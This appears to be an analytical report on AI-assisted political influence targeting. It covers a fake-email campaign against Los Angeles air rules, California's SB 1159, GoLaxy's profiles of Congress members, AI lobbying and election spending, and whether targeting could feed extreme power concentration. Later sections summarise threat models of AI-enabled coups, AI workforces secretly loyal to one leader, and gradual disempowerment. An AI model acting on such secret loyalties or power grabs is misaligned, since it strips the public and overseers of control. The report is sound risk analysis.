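The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. By June 2025 it had spent nearly two years on two rules to encourage people to replace gas furnaces and water heaters with electric ones. The rules would have set manufacturers targets for electric sales and charged them a fee on each gas appliance they sold, starting at $50 for a water heater and $100 for a furnace. The district expected the rules to prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. On June 6 its board rejected them 7 to 5 and sent them back to a committee.

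Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails against the rules, although most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. In February 2026 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that the emails had come through CiviClick, a Washington company that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reprints the story. CiviClick had been hired by Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant and partner at California Strategies, a large lobbying firm. The firm's clients include Sempra, the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company. The gas company publicly opposed the rules, but there is no proof that it or Sempra paid for the emails, and Klink didn't answer when reporters asked who had.

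At least some of the emails were false. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the district contacted 172 people whose names appeared on the emails. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it. Several messages supposedly from different people came from the same CiviClick address. Another email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that the district itself had written.

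The district couldn't work out how many of the 20,000 emails were false, and five replies are far too few to tell. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share of false emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't random, because people angry about a forged letter may be more likely to answer. Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, says the company contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. If so, about 4% of them would have had to agree for all the emails to be genuine, which is not impossible.

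It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the letters. CiviClick offers AI tools for personalising messages, but Clevinger told Takemura that the company didn't use them in this campaign. Dylan Plummer, a Sierra Club adviser, is highly skeptical of that denial. The three people who said they knew nothing about their letters would have been just as misrepresented if a person had written them.

The claim that the emails decided the vote is weaker still. Klink said in a sponsored magazine article that the emails "made a massive difference in turning the tide", and agency insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. But Klink and CiviClick were advertising their services, and environmental groups that lost the vote also have a reason to blame fake emails. The rules would have passed if two of the seven opponents had voted the other way, but neither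 news report identifies a member whose vote the emails changed.

The board was under a lot of other pressure. The gas company and its allies had encouraged mayors and other officials to write letters, testify and pass resolutions against the rules. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups among the opponents. The US Attorney in Los Angeles had warned that the federal government would sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the board's meeting, and many of those who opposed the rules were worried about cost. Some board members are local politicians and may have cared more about a neighbouring mayor's letter than about emails from strangers.

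The case fits normalisation better than equalisation. The emails may have cost little, but Klink's vendor had a database of half a million people and, in Klink's words, "knew the local targets" who would respond. A tenants' association with the same software would have had far fewer people to contact. The case also differs from the federal campaigns in *Public Pressure*, where astroturf was rare. One reason may be that 20,000 emails, a tiny number for a federal agency, are overwhelming for a regional board used to a handful.

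Similar cases have followed. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that at least 85 letters to the San Francisco Bay Area's regional air district came from a software company that uses AI. The Bay Area Council, a business-backed advocacy group, had paid the company. The air district's staff have since recommended delaying a rule on gas water heaters by a year. Green found in lobbying disclosures that Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The Council wouldn't explain what the money was for, and Takemura dates emails in the campaign to 2025, so the payment may be unrelated to them. In North Carolina, two county commissioners answered emails supporting a gas pipeline, then learned that their constituents hadn't sent them. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports that officials in several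 American communities received seemingly fake comments against renewable energy.

In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate the two California campaigns, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). No formal investigation had begun when Takemura wrote about the Southern California case.

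### Checking who is real

California state senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159 the day after the *Los Angeles Times* published its story. In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, he asked how he would know "what really matters to the public anymore" if AI reduces the effort of commenting to zero. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records final votes of 74 to 0 in the Assembly and 37 to 0 in the Senate. The governor signed the bill on September 30, 2026, and it should take effect on January 1, 2027, the usual date for California laws signed the year before.

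The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes the law as requiring comments at local government meetings to come from real people. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), also covers state agencies' rulemaking, requests for public records, and environmental and coastal planning. In all of these, an AI system does not count as a "person" or a "member of the public". However, people may still use AI for their own dealings with government if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". The law also forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted an agency.

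The ban on impersonation places no burden on honest groups. But it covers only impersonation with AI, so if CiviClick's denial is true, it wouldn't have applied to the Southern California emails, even the forged ones. An older California law on bots wouldn't have helped much either. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that law covers deception meant to sell something or influence an election, and an air board's vote is not a sale or an election.

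The limit on volume could burden small groups more than large ones. The First Amendment Coalition, which opposed the bill, gives the example of someone who requests records from many agencies to find out how common a practice is. A two-person charity might use AI to send such a request to 400 cities, and an official could decide that this isn't ordinary participation by one person. A large organisation might avoid this problem by dividing the requests among its staff. The law sets no numerical limit, so its effect will depend largely on how officials interpret it.

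SB 1159 allows agencies to use software to check for AI but doesn't require them to verify anyone's identity. The software may not help much with emails. The Assembly committee describes the law behind these tools as covering audio, images and video, and doesn't mention text. Kreps and Kriner wrote in 2023 that programs for detecting AI-written text could be almost 90% accurate. A program that wrongly flagged 10% of human writing would cast doubt on 100 of every 1,000 comments that people had written themselves. It also couldn't distinguish a forged letter from one that a real resident had written with AI, which the law allows.

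The South Coast district is considering a secure website for comments and a system that verifies that a human sent each one. Its own inquiry suggests that such a check could exclude many genuine comments. Only 5 of the 172 people the district contacted replied, or about 3%. If the district had counted only comments whose senders answered a follow-up email, a genuine campaign with 40 supporters might have been left with one comment, while a campaign with 20,000 might still have had nearly 600. People would probably respond more often if they knew their comment would not count otherwise, but some would still give up. A trade association that comments under its own name would pass the check easily, and a large campaign could pay staff to help its supporters through it.

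Checks could also discourage people who have reason to stay anonymous. Oakland Privacy, another opponent of SB 1159, notes that Californians can comment at local meetings without giving their real names. Tenants complaining about a landlord or workers complaining about an employer may rely on that. Plummer, whose organisation wants an investigation into the fake emails, also worries that new safeguards will put people off taking part.

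Planners interviewed by Planning Magazine suggest lighter checks, such as asking for a ZIP code or a question about the person's stake in the issue. Another option is to verify people first and then let them comment anonymously. A ZIP code takes seconds to type, but a vendor with a database of names and addresses could supply one for every forged letter. A rule could require anyone who submits comments in bulk to name the client and keep proof that each person agreed. This would burden small groups less, because the extra work would fall mostly on organisers of large campaigns, and a resident who writes one email would have nothing more to do.

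## What advantages do governments and AI companies have?

Small groups and large ones can buy many of the same AI tools, but governments and AI companies may also have models and private data that others can't buy. Better data would improve an influence map, and a better model might produce it faster or more accurately. AI companies also have a great deal of money to spend on politics, which can pay for the meetings and campaigns that come after the mapping.

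### Profiles of Congress

In April 2025, Brett Goldstein, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, received a link to 399 pages of documents, nearly all in Mandarin. They appeared to come from GoLaxy, a company in Beijing. Goldstein and Benson have since published them in *The GoLaxy Documents*, an archive on how the company uses AI to run influence operations.

Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* reports that GoLaxy had built profiles of at least 117 sitting members of Congress, more than a fifth of the total, and of over 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders. GoLaxy also seemed to be tracking journalists and thousands of right-wing influencers. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* describes the 117 as Republicans. The GoLaxy documents also cover AI personas, which are fake people on social media whose posts a language model tailors to a particular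 reader.

The Vanderbilt researchers say that GoLaxy has run campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan. No published evidence shows that it has run one against an American target or influenced any of the 117 members, though The Record says the personas were "possibly" at work in the United States. Max Lesser, a threat analyst at a Washington think tank, told Defense One that it is unclear whether AI makes influence operations more effective. US intelligence officials tracked foreign campaigns before the 2024 election but did not assess their effects, because that would have meant going through Americans' social media posts.

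GoLaxy denies the findings. It told the *New York Times* that its products rely mainly on open-source data and that it does not specially collect data on US officials. While reporters were asking questions, it deleted a section of its website about its relationships with government. A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company, and the documents indicate that GoLaxy has worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies. But nobody has publicly confirmed that the Chinese government controls it. GoLaxy pitched its tools to Chinese police and security officials, so its documents may overstate what the tools can do.

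If GoLaxy's denial is true, its data advantage over others who make such maps is modest, because anyone can collect what American politicians say in public. One House Democratic staffer collected such statements alone, while GoLaxy had nearly 1,000 employees. Secret data would be a bigger advantage. Brett Benson, the political scientist who studied the files with Goldstein, believes China can now use AI to exploit the records it has amassed by hacking. American officials blame China for the 2015 breach of the US government's personnel office. However, neither news report says the 117 profiles contain stolen records.

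### What people tell chatbots

AI companies could have a different kind of private data because people in politics use their products. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) interviewed congressional aides who use ordinary chatbots at work. One Republican aide uses Microsoft's Copilot to write amendments to spending bills, and the aide's subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing. Another aide went further and exported every contact and text message from a phone.

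Material like this would show what an office is drafting before any public record did. It would also show whom the staff talk to, including private contacts that maps built from public records leave out. How much of it a company can see depends on its contracts and privacy rules, and there is no evidence that any AI company has used it for lobbying. Still, a charity that campaigns against OpenAI has a reason to keep its influence map out of ChatGPT, since OpenAI may be able to see it.

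A company might also benefit from the advice its model gives. Mesa reports that in the September memo about a former Anthropic researcher's warning, the House Democratic staffer's Claude-built program also suggested that Hakeem Jeffries avoid echoing the researcher, because Anthropic had donated to Democrats. That advice suited Anthropic, but a human consultant might say the same about any large donor, and nothing suggests that Anthropic designed Claude to protect the company.

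### How far ahead the labs are

The public can use most leading models only through a service run by the developer or its partners. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run the model on their own computers. A group that wants to keep its map private therefore has a reason to prefer open-weight models, if they are good enough.

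*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a public closed model first reached its score on a combined index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights in November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

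Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI, a research group, uses its own index of capabilities, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 sets of test questions and separates the public sets from the private ones.

| Source | Basis of comparison | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Combined index, December 2026 | 93 days |
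| Epoch AI | Another index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

The gap may be wider on private tests because public questions can end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. A newly published bill is more like a private test, so the longer estimate may be a better guide to political work.

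Nobody outside the labs can measure how far their unreleased models are ahead of their public ones. Raschka notes only that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. That suggests the lead can matter a great deal in some fields, but it doesn't show how long the lead is. If the lead were three months, a lab's staff would be three months ahead of a charity subscribing to the lab's best public model, and about six months ahead of one running Kimi K3.1 Pro.

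### Whether a few months matter

A lead of this size probably matters little for mapping. ENGIE's system ran on a small, cheap model, and a specially trained small model outperformed much larger ones at predicting who gains or loses from an AI policy. The September memo to Jeffries came from a program whose author had no better models than the public ones of the time, and by December an open-weight model had caught up with them on Raschka's index.

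Mozilla concludes that both open and closed models can handle tasks that take less than eight hours. Most steps in mapping, such as deciding whether a bill is relevant or whether two names belong to the same person, are much shorter. But Mozilla's figures are for tasks that models complete in about half of their attempts, so a person would still have to check the results.

A lead in AI could matter more for the work that follows mapping, such as persuading people or running a long campaign with little supervision. OpenAI's later training, for instance, markedly changed how persuasive GPT-4o was. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, argues that costs fall sharply once an open model can do a task, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. If that pattern holds, mapping will become cheap for everyone, and the labs' lead will shift to tasks that are still hard.

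Governments may also be allowed to use a model in ways that its developer forbids to others. Anthropic, for example, has written exceptions to its general usage policy for selected government agencies. Developers have a harder time restricting open-weight models that groups run on their own computers, which helps both small groups and propagandists.

### More than 3,500 lobbyists

Money is the advantage with the most evidence. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) counted 3,570 people who lobbied the US federal government on AI in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the lobbyist-client pairings, and the other 18% involved unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients.

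Tanglis and O'Grady wrote the study for Public Citizen, which wants stricter regulation of AI. They searched disclosure forms for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "autonomous vehicles" and "data centers", so a lobbyist who mentioned AI once during a year of work on hospital bills counts as much as one who worked on nothing else. The search also misses anyone who worked on data centres but wrote only "energy infrastructure". Many of the lobbyists' clients aren't AI developers. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63, Meta with 55 and Intuit, which makes tax software, with 51.

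The study attributes the lack of federal regulation to this lobbying, but a count of lobbyists can't show that lobbying was the cause. In the same year, the Senate rejected a proposed ban on state AI laws. The ban's supporters got part of what they wanted in December 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order that attempts to stop states from regulating AI. A map of influence in the Senate would have been little use against that order, because the White House made the decision.

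AI companies' lobbying budgets have kept growing. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic together had spent slightly less than that in the first half of the year, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a *Financial Times* report. Both companies could afford far more, since each is worth close to $1 trillion according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

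The industry spends some of its money on time with a few carefully chosen people. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) describes how a dozen congressional aides traveled to Austin, Texas, to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies. The guests included aides to the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force. This was influence targeting, but it didn't require AI, since a lobbyist could have drawn up the guest list from a staff directory. A charity could make the same list with a chatbot but might not have the money for the trip.

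### Election money on both sides

AI developers and a few wealthy individuals gave more than $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups before the November 2026 elections, according to Campaign Legal Center. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they act independently of candidates, and dark money groups don't disclose their donors.

These donors don't all want the same policies. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

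Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who ran in a Democratic primary for the House in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores still lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an obvious ally.

In the general election, the networks mostly avoided close races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, which observers attributed to public hostility towards AI. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had already said in October that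 AI money in politics was clearly not working.

AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, less than half of what donors had given them. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left. Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit associated with Public First on the condition that none of it be spent on elections.

Money can buy influence even when it doesn't change who wins. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs spent money on candidates who were going to win anyway, to reward allies and improve their own record. The largest, Fairshake, backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones. A legislator who hears only that it won about 92% of its races may fear it more than the record justifies. Leading the Future also spent most of its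 general-election money on safe seats. The winners don't take office until January, so it is too early to tell whether this spending will affect how they vote on AI.

The two networks' donations may partly offset each other on how strictly to regulate AI. But AI companies, their staff and their investors fund both networks, so there may be no rich donor to oppose the two sides where they agree. OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Data Center Coalition, a trade group that lobbied the White House in 2025. Voters can still resist, and on election night they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

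### Regulatory capture in the news

Lobbying and donations are only two of the ways an industry can influence its regulators. Regulatory capture happens when public bodies come to serve the industry they oversee instead of the public. Birhane, Angius and colleagues looked for signs of it in 100 news articles for their 2026 study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, private meetings, the revolving door, bribery and hype, and found 249 instances. The most common kinds were trying to shape public debate (for example, by arguing that regulation stifles innovation) and ignoring or misinterpreting existing laws.

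These numbers depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. They took 25 from a collection that experts had compiled on regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around three global AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set but 3% of the Reuters stories, or about two of them. Lobbying can't have been that rare in practice, since thousands of people were registered to lobby on AI in Washington alone. Reporters learn about public speeches and lawsuits more easily than about private meetings, so news stories are a poor guide to how often companies use each tactic.

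Labeling the articles also took a lot of judgment. Two researchers read each article separately. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion, but another pair might have reached a different total. The categories are also broad, so a company publicly complaining about unfair rules counts as one instance, as does a company bribing an official.

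Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, a member of the team adds that the findings can't show that attempts at capture cause citizens to lose power. The study is more useful as a list of tactics to investigate. The list doesn't include using AI to choose which officials to approach, but reporters would rarely be able to notice that tactic.

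### Do AI companies target officials with their own models?

There is no public evidence that an AI company has used its own models for influence targeting. Their policy staff probably have, because political consultants often use AI for work. An Anthropic employee told Time that colleagues use Claude to work on messaging, search internal documents and compile project notes. A lobbyist could prepare for a meeting with a senator in the same way, but the employee was describing general office work.

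Anthropic's recruitment suggests it still values personal connections. It advertised for someone to build relationships with House Democrats and asked candidates for specific examples of their "proven relationships" with senior policymakers. The company could still use Claude to decide which relationships to build.

Neither high spending nor the election losses settle the question. Oil and drug companies spent heavily on lobbying for decades without language models, and even perfect knowledge of South Carolina's voters would not have made them like data centres.

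American lobbying disclosures list the lobbyists, clients, issues and amounts, but not the software anyone used. GoLaxy's profiles became known only because its internal files leaked. Proof that an AI company was doing something similar would probably also have to come from a leak, a lawsuit or a former employee.

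## Could influence targeting contribute to an extreme concentration of power?

Business associations, professional lobbies and large donors have more say than unorganised citizens in nearly all liberal democracies, according to research cited in *Programmable Participatory Governance* (2026). If AI mapping mostly helps the rich, this inequality will get worse. But even a much more unequal society could be far from one in which a few people make every important decision. An advantage in lobbying would lead to that only if it kept growing, extended to most areas of policy and became very hard to undo.

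### Three conditions

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, describes power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. It classes AI-driven power concentration as extreme only if AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, that power severely disempowers a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

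A company that uses AI to win a tax break has gained some power, but most people can still vote, strike and sue. A dictator may disempower nearly everyone in a country for decades and still die or fall to a coup. Stead and Hobbs list several ways in which AI might remove such limits:

- A ruler could replace the officials and officers whose support rulers have always needed.
- Workers and soldiers could become unnecessary, and so lose the power to refuse.
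- One country or company could get so far ahead that no rival could challenge it.
- AI systems could preserve a regime's values after its leader died.
- A society could become too dependent on an AI system to give it up.

A lobbying victory is not on this list, so influence targeting would matter mainly by helping to bring about something on the list. By this standard, the 2025 attempt to ban state AI laws was ordinary lobbying. AI companies would have gained from the ban, but a later Congress could have repealed it.

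### Power grabs, wealth and confusion

*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by Hadshar published in December 2025 by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes three dynamics that could concentrate power. In a power grab, someone uses AI to seize control of an institution, for example with military robots that obey one person. Economic forces could make a company or country rich enough to bypass existing institutions, or make governments depend on taxes from AI companies instead of from workers. In epistemic interference, most people lose the ability to understand what is happening and to act together in their own interests.

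Hadshar classifies influence targeting as a form of epistemic interference. AI could work intensively to win over each member of Congress on some issue, with a personalised approach that includes offers of money and superhuman AI help for the member's re-election campaign. Even a rich lobby today can't assign a full-time team of strategists to each of the 535 voting members, but it could with enough AI labour.

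This example involves more than persuasion. A member who doubts every argument may still want to be re-elected, and a free campaign team gives that member a reason to cooperate. This resembles Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbyists supply labour to busy legislators, except that the labour here would be better than anything the member could hire.

Hadshar thinks epistemic interference alone probably wouldn't be enough to produce extreme concentration, and worries more about all three dynamics together. Wealth can buy political influence, influence can protect wealth, and confusion makes both harder to oppose. In Hadshar's invented scenario for the 2030s, a president proposes to block a merger between two AI companies. A government council that runs on one company's AI produces economic models predicting collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. That company hardly needs to work out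 whom to lobby, because everyone who matters already takes advice from its systems.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, gives targeting a somewhat different role. It is mainly about AI workforces loyal to one leader, openly or secretly, but it also covers leaders with exclusive access to AI that is better than any human at strategy and persuasion. Such a leader could win elections, form alliances, exploit legal loopholes and dismantle checks on power one at a time, always with a plausible excuse.

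MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, call a similar ability "super-strategy". AI systems would work continuously to find leverage points, simulate thousands of plans and predict how key people will behave. This resembles an influence map that also recommends actions. However, they imagine that each user would have this help. It would concentrate power only if some users had much better versions than others, or much more money to act on the advice.

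*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without any plot or ambitious leader. In its scenario, companies replace workers with AI because it is profitable, then use their growing wealth, through lobbying for example, to shift laws and public opinion in favour of replacing more of them. People may lose influence to AI systems instead of to a small group of humans, which is a different outcome from the one Stead and Hobbs define. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

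### From a better map to permanent rules

Influence targeting could lead to an extreme concentration of power only if four things happened in turn: an actor gained a lasting lead in targeting, the lead produced policy victories, the victories added to the actor's resources or weakened its rivals, and the resulting rules became irreversible.

**A lasting lead.** The lead is currently small. The best downloadable models are only months behind the best public ones, and mapping doesn't require the best model. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said that if AI advanced no further, the result would be a moderate concentration of power of a historically familiar kind.

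Forethought gives several reasons why the gap between developers might grow. Training costs could drive out all but the richest, and a government could merge its country's projects into one. AI that does AI research could cause an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of systems quickly builds a better one. A lead of a few months could then become a huge difference in ability. Developers may also keep their strongest models to themselves for safety reasons. Hadshar adds that it will become easier to turn money into knowledge. Today, a billionaire who wants to understand a committee has to hire people, who work at human speed, but later may be able to run a million copies of a model.

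**Policy victories.** The evidence suggests that ordinary lobbying does not reliably win. Professional lobbyists had little measurable effect in most of the experiments, most lobbying campaigns in Washington failed, and AI companies' election spending won few close races. Knowing better whom to target doesn't remove the obstacles to winning.

Technical rules may be easier to influence than prominent bills. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes companies with the knowledge and legal talent to shape draft language, comment on rules and fight over their meaning in court, while federal agencies are short of staff who understand AI. An agency without enough of these staff may depend on the companies for the facts.

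**Self-reinforcing policy victories.** Some policy victories give the winner more resources to pursue the next one. A company that wins a subsidy has more money afterwards, and one that gets a costly licence requirement imposed on smaller competitors may both earn more and face weaker rivals. Many other victories don't have this effect, such as when a charity gets a chemical banned. Forethought mentions that the leading AI project could extend its lead by lobbying for restrictions on competitors. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly suggest that a company or country could use temporary influence to shape regulation that solidifies its power.

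*Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on AI's environmental risks, describes a loop of this kind. Those with the most influence over AI development have strong incentives to resist environmental rules, and weaker rules leave their position intact. The report gives the EU's AI Act as an example. But a loop can protect an existing advantage without increasing it. The 2025 ban on state laws would have saved money for every AI company, including the leader's rivals, so it would have strengthened the industry against the states without helping one company dominate the others.

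Opposition may also grow as the stakes rise. *Law Proofing the Future* quotes the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued that when a larger group seeks a transfer, fewer people are left to pay for it, and each of them fights harder. In a population of 100, if 10 people gain $1 each at the others' expense, the other 90 lose about 11 cents each. If 50 people gain $1 each, the other 50 lose $1 each, about nine times as much. Opposition would be weak at first against a single company that took a little from each of millions of people, but it would grow as the company asked for more, provided that people noticed.

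**Rules that nobody can reverse**  Most laws can be repealed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that concentration of power alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts it must explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers the narrower question of what could stop governments from restraining AI development in the future. Barnett rates the influence of AI companies as reversible, society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, and the release of catastrophically dangerous models as almost impossible to reverse. These are one researcher's judgements, but they suggest how lobbying could have permanent effects even if the companies later lost their influence. If a company's lobbying delayed a rule on tracking AI chips by five years, a new government could pass the rule quickly,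 but by then it might be unable to find the chips.

Dependence on AI revenue could be another example. In the interview, Hadshar compares it to the "resource curse", in which governments that live off oil need their citizens less. Norway has stayed democratic, perhaps because its institutions were strong before it found oil. But Hadshar says oil provides only about 30% of Norway's government revenue, against roughly 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. If oil's share of revenue matters more than the strength of institutions, a democracy that drew nearly all its revenue from AI companies might not stay democratic. Elections might continue without deciding much, an outcome that *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025) calls a façade of democracy.

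### What compounding requires

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the advantage lasting. Suppose an actor starts with 20% of the influence over policy, so its odds against everyone else are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. In each cycle it wins something, gains resources and multiplies its odds by 1.2. After n cycles, its share of influence is

s = 0.25 × 1.2ⁿ / (1 + 0.25 × 1.2ⁿ)

After ten cycles the odds are about 1.55 to 1 and the share is 61%. If opponents fully offset the gain each time, the share stays at 20%. These numbers are invented, only to show what compounding requires. Nobody has measured such a growth factor for any real organisation.

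| What happens in each cycle | Share after ten cycles |
|---|---|
| The odds grow by a factor of 1.2 | 61% |
| Opponents offset half the gain, so the odds grow by a factor of 1.1 | 39% |
| The actor wins seven cycles, and opponents win three and divide the odds by 1.2 each time | 34% |
| The actor's lead fades, so the gain halves each time (20%, 10%, 5% and so on) | 27% |
| Opponents offset the whole gain | 20% |

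A lead that fades as others catch up adds only about seven points in total, however long the process continues. To gain more, an actor would have to keep renewing its lead, so the outcome depends heavily on whether AI research speeds itself up. Even 61% would not be extreme concentration, since the other side would still have 39% and could win many fights.

The length of a cycle matters too. If each cycle lasts as long as a two-year Congress, ten take twenty years, which gives voters and courts many chances to react. If an AI company could win something useful from regulators every three months, ten cycles would take two and a half years, less than one presidential term. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that technology may speed up while elections and official procedures keep to their old schedules.

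### Rivals, persuasion and backlash

Opponents can also make maps and target the same people. Anthropic and OpenAI's president have already paid for opposing election campaigns. Hadshar argues that almost everyone would lose from extreme concentration of power, including most people who are powerful today, so nearly everyone has a reason to resist it.

People who have a reason to resist may still fail to do so. Companies may oppose each other on one law but agree on another, and when they agree, the richest potential opponents are missing. In the interview, Hadshar also notes that AI companies and countries are pursuing their own advantage now, even though a race could leave most of them worse off. If change is fast or hard to follow, people may not notice in time that they have a common interest.

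Persuasion might also have a low ceiling, as Hadshar acknowledges, because people may already be fairly good at resisting manipulation. Even much better AI would then add little. Recent experiments make a ceiling at human level unlikely for conversations with the public. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI systems moved the opinions of people in the UK 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did. The AI systems were also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

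The AI's advantage apparently came from supplying more information faster. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Its advantage was also smaller with people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 for those who knew less). A senator's office that reads one page and knows the subject well may therefore be hard to persuade. If AI persuasion becomes common, officials may also become more suspicious of every argument, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect of people in general.

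Exposure can provoke a backlash. Through the mid-2010s, large technology companies were among society's most trusted institutions, according to an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. A reaction in many countries then led to heavy regulation and, in the United States, to bipartisan agreement that too few companies have too much power.

But people can react only to what they see. A television advertisement is public, while a tailored offer to one member of Congress may be known only to the two parties. Some hidden efforts are discovered. Barnett cites a report that an AI company had apparently funded an AI-written news site devoted to discrediting critics. That site was public, and quiet targeting of officials would be harder to find. Backlash is therefore a better safeguard against a prominent campaign than against a series of small changes to technical rules.

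### Armed force

Control of armed force may matter much more than lobbying, because someone who commands enough soldiers or robots doesn't need to win over a committee. According to Forethought, there were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and some succeeded with only a few battalions because other forces didn't intervene. Coups have been rare in mature democracies because soldiers there stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same. If militaries replaced soldiers with AI systems that obeyed one person, that protection would disappear.

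Hadshar and Davidson disagree about how central such power grabs are. In the interview, Hadshar puts more weight than Davidson does on wealth and on people's ability to understand events. If Davidson is right, influence targeting is a side issue in most of the dangerous scenarios.

Yet targeting could help someone get into a position to use force. Officials have to decide whether military AI should refuse illegal orders, whether the armed forces should buy it from more than one company, and who may inspect the systems. A few people in a defence ministry or on a congressional committee may settle such questions with little press coverage. A company or head of state that wanted a weaker rule could identify those people and concentrate on influencing them. This seems the most plausible way for influence targeting to contribute to an extreme outcome, because it requires winning only a few obscure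 decisions, not decades of growing influence over policy in general. It remains hypothetical, and the military systems in these scenarios would have to be far more capable than those of 2025, when Forethought was writing.

### Safeguards

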